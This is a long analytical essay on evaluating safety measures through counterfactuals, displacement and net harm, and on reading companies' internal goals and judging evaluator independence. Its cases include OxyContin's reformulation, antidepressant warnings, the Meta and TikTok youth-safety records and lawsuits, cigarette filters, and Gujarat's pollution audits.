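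A legal requirement is a poorer guide to whether a measure works. The weaker airbags and the net worked without being required by law, while the advanced airbags that NHTSA later required brought no measurable further gain. Researchers have found little sign that the 1,500-hour rule for pilots, which is also law, prevents crashes. But a law can make an effective measure universal. Without the Oil Pollution Act, some owners would probably have kept cheaper single-hulled tankers in service for longer.

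Outside counting helps indirectly, by letting people find out whether a safety measure works and correct it if it doesn't, as crash investigators did with the first ground-proximity warnings. It appears in nearly every row of the table partly because the cases are famous successes, and a measure can hardly become one if no one has counted the harm.

The five physical measures also differ from WhatsApp's forwarding limit in that each acts just before the injury or spill, whatever led up to it. A child-resistant cap is meant to stop a child who already has the bottle from getting at the tablets, and a second hull is meant to hold the oil in after a rock has pierced the first. A rumour has to reach people, convince them and bring a crowd together before anyone is hurt, so there are many more steps at which the effect of a forwarding limit can disappear. Most safety features on social media and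 chatbots are closer to the forwarding limit than to the physical measures. A feature that blocks an adult's message to a child is an exception, because it acts on the contact itself.

Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are not a random sample. Researchers study measures that have records, such as deaths at one bridge or accidents that the Coast Guard must investigate. A feature that a company quietly dropped after a year usually leaves no data, and regulators have more reason to publicise rules that worked than those that failed.

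These cases therefore don't show how often reactive measures reduce harm in general. Suppose companies and governments adopt 100 such measures, researchers evaluate ten, and eight of the ten reduce harm. The success rate among those studied is 80%, but the overall rate could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 90 work, to 98%, if all of them do.

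## Check whether harm moved elsewhere or a new harm appeared

Child-resistant caps prevented hundreds of deaths, and a toddler who can't open a bottle of aspirin rarely looks for another drug. Adults addicted to a painkiller often do, so a painkiller redesigned to resist abuse may have saved no lives overall, although the redesign worked as its maker intended. Researchers had to count deaths from other drugs to find that out.

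### OxyContin's crush-resistant pill

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. Each pill therefore holds a large dose, and people found they could get all of it at once by crushing the pill and snorting or injecting it. Purdue faced regulatory scrutiny over this misuse, and its patent was also running out, as Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*. In August 2010, Purdue began shipping only a new version that turns gummy when crushed.

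Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014 (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*). Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

The whole country got the new pill at the same time, so there was no untreated group to compare. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before 2010, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the highest misuse rates.

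They did. Until 2010 a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with its heroin deaths, but from 2011 heroin deaths climbed faster in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point of earlier misuse, OxyContin misuse later fell by 0.8 points and heroin deaths rose by 2.5 per 100,000:

2.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.1

Each percentage-point drop in misuse due to the new pill came with about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The result held without Florida, which was closing its "pill mills" (clinics that sold opioids freely) at about the same time. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and heroin prices had not fallen further in the exposed states than elsewhere.

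The study's most quoted figure is that the new pill caused up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The death rate grew by 101%, compared with an estimated 21% without the change. But the 21% estimate is for a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as the start of a new trend and chose the one that fitted the data best. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids examined showed a significant downward turn in the third quarter of 2010, so a general crackdown on painkillers probably doesn't explain the change.

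They also sorted the states into four groups by how much oxycodone each had received and how many heroin deaths each had had before 2010, using the deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change in three of the groups, but not in the states where both oxycodone and heroin had been plentiful. The new pill may therefore have saved some lives where heroin was hard to find.

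### The dispute over heroin

Evans and colleagues could not rule out that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. They did not demonstrate it either, although they say it happened when summarising their results. Alpert and colleagues found no clear effect on total overdose deaths, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

The balance may also change over time. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states for longer and found that the more exposed ones later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine, and that overdoses increased overall. But a pill that is hard to abuse might prevent some people from ever becoming addicted, and that benefit could take many years to appear.

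Some researchers doubt that the new pill had much to do with heroin. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth concluded from detailed sales records that OxyContin users had mostly moved to generic oxycodone, which earlier studies had overlooked. They found no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) looked at West Virginia, where most opioid pills were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. The shift there from prescription to illicit opioid deaths fitted the mid-2011 peak in total pill shipments better than the arrival of the new OxyContin. But they studied only one rural state, and they acknowledge that their method can't establish causes.

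Graham and colleagues found evidence that some people moved from OxyContin to Opana ER before heroin, which partly reconciles these accounts. Sales of Opana ER, another strong slow-release opioid that people could crush, jumped after August 2010. By January 2012, the increase equalled about 41% of OxyContin's decline. Its maker then reformulated it too, and the states that had used it most saw another wave of heroin deaths. The researchers estimate that without the shift to Opana ER, heroin deaths would have grown by up to 33% less between 2009 and 2016 in states with the same earlier use of OxyContin.

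Taken together, the studies make it likely that a shift to heroin occurred. Its size is much less certain, and 80% is best treated as an upper limit.

Opana ER also shows how a safety feature can create a new harm. The reformulated pill was harder to snort, but people could still dissolve and inject it. In 2015, a rural county in Indiana had an HIV outbreak among people who shared needles to inject it. Two years later, the Food and Drug Administration asked the manufacturer to take the pill off the market.

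### A rule for the net effect

All of this fits into one subtraction:

net effect = harm prevented − harm displaced − harm created

The measure of harm prevented covers only the place where the feature operates, so any harm that moves elsewhere has to be subtracted. Any new harm the feature creates may affect people who were never at risk before.

In an invented example, 10,000 people misuse a painkiller, and 1% of them die from it each year. A new pill stops all of them from misusing it, which prevents 100 deaths. But 20% of them switch to a street drug that kills 3% of its users each year, so 60 of those 2,000 people die. The new pill also swells when wet, and five ordinary patients choke to death on it:

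100 − 60 − 5 = 35

The manufacturer could truthfully report 100 fewer deaths from misuse of its product, nearly three times the real gain.

The danger of the substitute matters as much as the number of people who switch. In the example, a fifth of the users moved to a drug three times as deadly, so displacement cancelled 0.2 × 3 = 60% of the benefit. If the street drug were five times as deadly, displacement would cancel the whole benefit, and the five choking deaths would make the new pill harmful overall.

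Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in drug treatment, 33% of whom replaced it with other drugs after the change. Of those, 70% switched to heroin, or 23% of the whole group. As a rough estimate, even on the generous assumption that everyone else became safe, heroin would have cancelled the benefit if it was a little over four times as deadly per user as the old pill. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a 2020 FDA review which found that people snorted and injected OxyContin less but swallowed it more.

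Safety features are also limited in how much harm they can prevent. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, an article about Canada's debate over abuse-deterrent pills, notes that most of the country's opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting pills meant for swallowing, so even a perfect crush-resistant pill could not have prevented those deaths.

### Warnings on antidepressants

In 2003 the FDA began warning that antidepressants might make some young people suicidal, and in October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, on the drugs' labels. Its analysts had pooled 24 trials with about 4,400 children and teenagers. Around 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely but did not tell them to stop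 prescribing.

Many doctors prescribed less anyway. In a 2014 BMJ study, Christine Lu and colleagues compared antidepressant use in 11 American health plans with its earlier trend. By the second year after the warnings, use was 31% below the trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults, whom the warning did not yet cover. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% above the trend among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults, but suicides did not measurably change.

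The researchers used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts because the health plans often failed to record whether an injury was deliberate. Catherine Barber and other injury researchers objected that the proxy was poor because it includes accidents and recreational overdoses and misses attempts with common painkillers such as paracetamol. They also pointed out that other national data on self-harm among young people showed no matching rise. The fall in treatment is therefore well supported, but the rise in suicide attempts depends heavily on a disputed proxy.

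Britain's regulator advised against most SSRI antidepressants for under-18s in 2003, and prescriptions dropped sharply. In 2008, Benedict Wheeler and colleagues reported no clear resulting change in suicides or hospital admissions for self-harm among young people.

The case against the American warning has since grown stronger, though it isn't settled. In 2020 Lu and colleagues reported that a long decline in youth suicides had reversed after the warnings. In a 2024 systematic review in Health Affairs, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues kept only the 11 studies with the designs least prone to bias. They found that doctor's visits for depression, diagnoses and treatment had all fallen, and that poisonings and suicide deaths had then risen. Only one of the 11 studies had checked whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warning, and it found no increase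 in monitoring.

Soumerai had worked on the 2014 study too, so he was partly reviewing his own group's research. Studies of national suicide trends also can't separate the warning's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in young people's lives. Glen Spielmans and colleagues argued in 2020 that these studies were too weak to outweigh the randomised trials behind the warning. But those trials measured what the drugs did to patients who took them, so they could not measure what happened to young people whose depression went untreated because the warning had frightened their doctor or parents.

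### Hospitals after data breaches

Hospitals often tighten computer security after losing patients' records. They may add login steps, lock idle screens sooner or restrict who can open a file. Each change slows nurses and doctors down a little.

In *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (2019), Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann asked whether that time matters to patients. They combined the government's list of breaches with quality data on 3,025 American hospitals from 2012 to 2016, and compared changes at breached hospitals with changes at the others. In the three years after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, a heart tracing that guidelines call for within ten minutes. The share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or 36 extra deaths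 per 10,000 patients.

The causal claim is plausible but uncertain. The researchers had no data on what any hospital did to its computers. They inferred that security changes caused the delays because the delays followed breaches and lasted for years. But a hospital that is short of staff or replacing its records system might be more likely both to suffer a breach and to treat patients slowly. The two measures also cover different patients. The published electrocardiogram times came mainly from emergency patients who were transferred or sent home, while the death rates covered people admitted to hospital. The government averages those death rates over three years, so they can't show exactly when a change began.

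Hospitals' login records would be better evidence because they show how long staff wait. Researchers could also study hospitals that tightened security without having had a breach. If care slowed there too, the security changes would be a much more likely cause.

Even with a firm estimate, the prevented harm (stolen records) would be hard to compare with the created harm (deaths). Subtracting one from the other requires deciding how many breaches are as bad as one death, so an honest assessment would report the two separately.

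### Banned forums and deepfake sites

In 2015 Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and another devoted to racism. In 2017 Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared members of the banned forums with similar users of forums that Reddit had not banned. Many members of the banned forums stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

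The bans worked on Reddit, and the harm did not simply move to other forums on the site. But some users left for Voat, a rival with looser rules, and the study did not measure what people wrote after leaving Reddit. The benefit to Reddit's remaining users is well supported, but the study does not show how much harm moved elsewhere on the internet.

In February 2018 Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a forum for face-swapped pornography of celebrities with more than 90,000 subscribers. Many members moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). That site became one of the largest of its kind.

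MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its services. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treated the two events as one and looked for changes at three other sites. It compared each site's deepfake section with a synthetic control built from that site's other pornographic sections.

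| Site and section | Average weekly posts compared with the control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer | 0.167 |

The 4chan increase is the largest of the three but has the weakest statistical support. The extra 3,294 posts equal nearly a third of the board's average weekly traffic, and when the researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% were requests for fake explicit images, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. To get the p-value, they repeated the analysis on other 4chan boards as if each had been the target, and the requests board departed furthest from its control. With ten boards in the ranking, any given board would come first by chance one time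 in ten, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.100, however large the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the result significant because it is the lowest possible value, but it doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05, which would have taken at least 20 boards to reach.

4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April and was only just recovering when the House voted. If people who wanted fake images came back sooner than users of the other boards, the gap could have opened even if neither the law nor the closure had any effect.

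The other increases have lower p-values but problems of their own. Posts on Website A began to outpace the comparison sections in mid-March, weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline that month, or the section may have been growing anyway. Website B's "AI-generated" tag can include pictures of people who don't exist. AI image tools also improved throughout 2025, which would have increased posts under that tag but not in most of the comparison sections.

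The study's figures also suggest that not all of the increase came from MrDeepfakes. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Some former MrDeepfakes viewers may have started posting elsewhere, but much of the rise would probably have happened anyway. The researchers also did not subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes or count how many people viewed the images, so they could not calculate a net effect.

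The study provides good evidence that deepfake posting at these sites did not fall sharply in the five months after the vote. The law's main safety measure for platforms, a duty to remove reported images within 48 hours, did not take effect until May 2026, so the study can't show whether it works.

### What to count, and when to expect displacement

| Part of the rule | What to count | Who usually has the data |
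|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | The targeted harm on the product, compared with the estimated counterfactual | The company, sometimes a regulator |
| Harm displaced | The same harm through the likeliest substitutes, among the same people if possible | Coroners, hospitals, police, rival companies |
| Harm created | Side effects listed before launch, including those on people who were never at risk | Hospitals, schools, users who left or complained |

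Companies generally have only the data in the top row. A chatbot company can count the dangerous requests its model refuses, but it can't see whether the people who made them then asked another chatbot. It also has little reason to count the people who go without help because its model refuses too much.

Displacement is likely when a substitute is cheap, familiar and close at hand, and when people want the blocked thing enough to look for it. Heroin was all three in some states and harder to find in others, and displacement varied accordingly. Deepfake makers can switch sites in minutes. Displacement is less likely when nobody is seeking the harm, as when a child finds a bottle of aspirin, or when the urge tends to pass, which may be why most people don't seem to have gone elsewhere after the Golden Gate Bridge net was installed. It can also be weak when the substitute lacks what attracted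 people to the original. A user who enjoys provoking a large audience loses most of that audience by moving from Reddit to a small rival.

A count of deaths from every cause includes harm prevented, displaced and created, but a real benefit can be too small to show up in it. If a country has 10,000 overdose deaths a year, chance alone will often move the figure by 100 or more, so the 35 lives saved in the earlier example would not show up. Evaluators therefore need separate counts for the most likely substitutes as well as the total, and need to choose those substitutes before they see the results.

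## Read the company's own goals and measures

Outsiders can count injuries and test an app, but only the company knows what it expected a safety feature to achieve. Its internal records may show how it planned to measure success, who approved the feature, which stronger options it rejected because of cost, and whether it revised the feature after a poor test. They sometimes contain the only measurement of the feature's effect.

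The planned measure determines when a team can stop working on a feature. Engineers who are supposed to reduce late-night use have to keep working on a time limit that doesn't reduce it, but if their target is favourable press coverage, they can stop once the articles appear.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023, about three weeks before its chief executive testified to Congress, TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode and keep watching.

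Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024. Kentucky's complaint drew on confidential internal documents, and Kentucky Public Radio was able to copy the text that officials had tried to black out. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that TikTok measured the success of its time-limit tool by how it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media ...". In TikTok's tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. According to the complaint, the company did not revisit the issue. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

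TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed out that it had introduced default time limits voluntarily. It also criticised NPR for publishing material that a judge had since sealed. The statement NPR published included no other figures for the limit's effect.

A small average change can hide a larger benefit to a few people. If one teenager in 20 watched for half an hour less each day and the rest watched as much as before, the average would fall by only 1.5 minutes. But there is reason to doubt that many teenagers benefited. A limit that teenagers can dismiss depends on their self-control, and another TikTok document states that "Minors do not have executive function to control their screen time".

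The test result is the evidence that the limit did little. The choice of target doesn't prove that the limit failed, because a team that cared only about public trust could still have built one that worked. But the target helps explain why TikTok didn't change the limit after the test.

### Hiding like counts on Instagram

Meta's experiment with hiding like counts is a harder case, because the company hoped the feature would improve its reputation, but it may also have helped teenagers. In 2019 the company, then named Facebook, tested Project Daisy, which hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who had posted it. The aim was to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes they got.

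Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the internal documents about Daisy in 2021 as part of the "Facebook Papers". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, quotes statements in them that Daisy would signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and improve its "reputation and positioning". The Wall Street Journal, which saw the documents first, reported that senior executives told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that the press and parents would take a launch as a sign that Facebook cared about its users.

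Accounts differ on whether the tests showed a benefit:

| Account | What it says about the effect |
|---|---|
| Slide presented to Zuckerberg in 2020, as quoted by the Wall Street Journal | No movement in "overall well-being measures" |
| Meta's researchers, as quoted in the Harvard paper | Likes mattered less to users, but the case for launching was "a judgment call" |
| The Harvard paper's own summary | "positive effects on their well-being", referring to teenagers |
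| Instagram's public explanation, May 2021 | "beneficial for some, and annoying to others" |

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. People in the tests cared less about likes and reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". One was pleased that nobody else would notice when a post flopped. Overall well-being is closer than these reactions to the harm that worried parents, and by the Journal's account it did not change, although a short test could easily miss a small improvement. The documents therefore support the claim that hiding likes relieved some social pressure, but not the claim that it made teenagers less depressed or anxious in general.

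The change also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0% in the test, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Bloomberg had put Instagram's 2019 advertising revenue at about $20 billion, so a 1% loss would have been roughly $200 million a year.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, citing "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics". They recommended dropping it on Facebook, where teenagers had responded similarly but made up only about 5% of users. Instagram did not launch it that March, and a later document discussed blocking it because it had missed commercial targets. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, but users had to switch it on.

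Instagram explained that it made hiding like counts optional because some people use them to find out what is popular. People in the tests had said the same, so revenue was not the only possible reason. But Instagram could have served those people by hiding the counts by default and letting users turn them back on. A group of states later alleged that Meta had misrepresented its decision not to hide the counts by default for young users, according to an extract from their complaint, *Facebook and Instagram's Utilization of Dopamine-Driven Features to Foster User Engagement* (@metaeatsbrains, 2023).

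The executives hoped for good publicity, but hiding like counts would relieve the same pressure whatever they wanted. Their hope may have influenced which version they released, since an optional feature could earn much of the credit while the company gave up less.

The Harvard paper also describes measures that Meta rejected. The head of Instagram and several other executives supported a 2019 plan to disable certain beauty filters, but Zuckerberg turned it down. According to the states' complaint, he did so in April 2020, saying people clearly wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. In August 2021 he refused a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying, saying staffing was "too constrained".

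### What the Meta lawsuits decided

Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports that a law firm representing American school districts accused Meta in November 2025 of intentionally designing its youth safety features to be ineffective and rarely used, and of blocking tests of features that might slow its growth. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the company's safety work "broadly effective" and said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The underlying documents were not public at the time. Outside audits had found many of Instagram's tools ineffective, but audits can't show that Meta intended this.

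The filing also says that Meta stopped a study in 2020 after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Stone said the study's method was flawed. Two versions of the Reuters story on the filing describe the research differently. One says that it also covered Instagram and that staff assured a senior executive its conclusions were valid. The other, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook and one staff member who defended the conclusions.

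Several cases against Meta reached court in 2026, but none of the outcomes settles whether the company meant its safety features to fail. In March a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and YouTube for a young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In YouTube's case, the jurors had to decide whether the company knew or should have known that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors (Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form*, 2026), a test that a company can fail through carelessness.

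The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about safety, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. To reach that number, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because they did not know the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The penalty therefore reflects how many young people Meta misled rather than how many were harmed.

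In August the judge in that case, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. Meta said it would appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*. Biedscheid also found that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit, and he barred it from weakening them for five years unless the state or the court agrees. His finding fits the idea that legal pressure can produce better features, but he did not measure whether the improvements had reduced harm.

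Meta settled two other cases. In May, shortly before trial, it settled the first of the school districts' cases (Claims Journal, 2026). In August, in the second week of trial, it settled a case brought by state attorneys general, agreeing to pay up to $17 billion and add new protections. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing.

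These cases also revived Project Daisy. Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts from New Mexico's teenagers by default and to allow changes only if a parent agrees. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a similar term in the settlement as a ban, while Bansal and Hendrix describe it as a default. The settlement also bans cosmetic-procedure filters for under-18s, about six years after Zuckerberg rejected the plan on beauty filters.

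The New Mexico order isn't evidence that like counts do more harm than other features. Biedscheid thought that autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations also encouraged compulsive use, but he didn't restrict them. They are closely tied to how a platform presents content, which the First Amendment and a federal law on users' posts may protect, and restricting them at only one company could have badly hurt its ability to compete.

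### Who chose the documents

The companies' opponents selected most of the internal documents made public in these lawsuits. If staff wrote 50,000 messages about a safety feature and 1% sounded cynical, a lawyer could quote 500 messages without including a sincere one.

A test result is harder to distort than a remark in a chat, so TikTok's 1.5-minute figure deserves more weight than the project manager's comment about its goal. Trial evidence is also stronger than an extract in a complaint, because the company has had a chance to answer it. For example, Meta's lawyers had a chance to put in context a slide Biedscheid cited from a 2020 Meta presentation, in which arrows led from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent".

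A company can correct a misleading extract by publishing the whole document. If it doesn't, that counts slightly against it, though it may have legal reasons for withholding it. A lack of damaging documents proves little, because companies that expect lawsuits may put less in writing.

### Cigarette filters

Lawsuits against tobacco companies made public a much larger collection of documents spanning decades. In the early 1950s, scientists linked smoking to lung cancer and popular magazines spread the news. The companies responded by promoting filters, and filter cigarettes rose from about 1% of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half in 1960.

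In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, proposed a filter material that would change colour as smoke passed through it. He acknowledged that the colour change would probably do little or nothing to make the filter more efficient, but thought its advantages for advertising and sales were obvious.

Smoking machines, which took puffs of a fixed size, drew less tar from many of the new cigarettes. But people who switched to them often took bigger puffs, smoked more or covered the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence did not indicate a benefit to public health from 50 years of changes in cigarette design. Filters may even have done harm by reassuring smokers who would otherwise have quit.

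The filter began partly as a sincere attempt to reduce harm. Bradford Harris, a historian, found in a 2011 article in the journal Tobacco Control that companies spent millions of dollars in the 1950s and 1960s trying to make filters that worked, and that their designers seem to have been optimistic. By the mid-1960s they had realised that the harmful parts of the smoke were largely the parts that satisfied smokers, but the companies kept promoting filters. The filter had become a marketing tool, so the most important records are those from after its makers learned that it didn't work.

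### What press releases leave out

Without a lawsuit or a leak, the public has to rely mainly on what companies announce. Ma and colleagues studied 352 press releases and safety articles from 2019 to 2024, in which claims about effectiveness often came without evidence a reader could check. YouTube, for instance, said a new classifier would remove "2X more" predatory comments but gave no baseline. Doubling the share removed could mean going from 1% to 2%, which would leave nearly all of those comments online, or from 45% to 90%, which would remove most of them.

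The announcements were often vague about simpler matters too. Some used words such as "testing" and "rolling out", which left it unclear whether a feature was available yet. TikTok and Meta also raised the age below which some protections applied without saying this was a change. About 31% of the material concerned what young people see, and only 3% concerned who can get onto a platform.

The researchers looked for recurring themes and did not count how many claims lacked evidence, so a failure rate can't be calculated from their study. They also left out transparency reports and the risk assessments that companies write for regulators, which might contain better evidence. One of the researchers, Damon McCoy, gave expert testimony that supported the case against Meta in the New Mexico trial.

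### Is a costly feature a sincere one?

People who can't see a company's internal records sometimes judge its sincerity by what it spends. A company that wants only good publicity should choose the cheapest feature that earns it, so choosing an expensive one suggests that it wants more than publicity.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors gives this argument some support, because the company gave up keen users when it could have added another warning. Project Daisy is a contrasting case that also supports it, because Meta hesitated over a version that reduced revenue and eventually released an optional one that probably cost less.

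But a company may also spend a great deal to protect its reputation or weaken its rivals. Meta's settlement with the states could cost $17 billion over ten years, or $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, also describes the deal as an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube.

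The terms make that reading plausible. Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if its main rivals accept similar restrictions and payments, in which case its default limit for teenagers would also drop from two hours a day to one. Within hours of the news, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. If they do, Meta could lose fewer teenagers to its competitors, and teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram would have fewer places to keep scrolling.

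The cost of a safety feature is also a poor guide to whether it reduces harm. Tobacco companies spent millions on filters that failed. Carmakers prevented children's deaths by making airbags inflate less forcefully, a change that probably cost them little.

When a feature is meant to reduce use, though, the revenue it costs the company is evidence of its effect. Platforms that sell advertising lose revenue when teenagers spend less time on them, so a time limit that costs such a company almost nothing can't have reduced use by much. TikTok's limit reduced it by only 1.4%. Lost revenue doesn't prove that users benefited, however. Instagram's 1% loss of revenue suggests that hiding like counts changed what people did on the app, but not that they felt any better.

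## Judge who did the evaluating

Meta's figures on its teenage users and its critics' tests of Instagram both came from people with a stake in the result. Independent evaluation means testing by people whom the company neither selects, pays nor can silence. Few evaluations fully meet all of those conditions, so it helps to ask about each part of independence separately:

- **Who chose the evaluator?** A company that picks its evaluator can replace one who brings bad news.
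- **Who pays?** An evaluator who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.
- **What access did the evaluator get?** Anyone with a phone can show that a filter fails, but only someone with the company's records can count how many families use it.
- **Who controls publication?** A contract may let the company delay, edit or bury the findings.
- **Do the results have consequences?** A company can ignore an honest report if nobody acts on it.

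An evaluation can do well on some of these and badly on others. The university researchers who tested 86 social media features in 2026 chose what to test and published their findings, but they saw only what an ordinary user sees. A company's own analysts can see almost everything but usually need permission to publish any of it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke.

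Auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors must have skipped some measurements. They did so under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

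Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
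2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

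The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors, and compared the two sets of readings.

Many of the auditors had apparently invented soot and dust readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. The engineers found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

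The pattern was similar, though less extreme, across all the pollutants. These percentages are calculated from the study's estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

When a plant's own auditor reported a reading within the limit, the report was therefore false at least a third of the time (29 ÷ 85). Under the new system, about 8% of such reports were false. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

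### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at most of the plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the team's own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

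The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the worst polluters did most of the cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator responded to pollution. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of its responses when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at the plants most likely to face these penalties.

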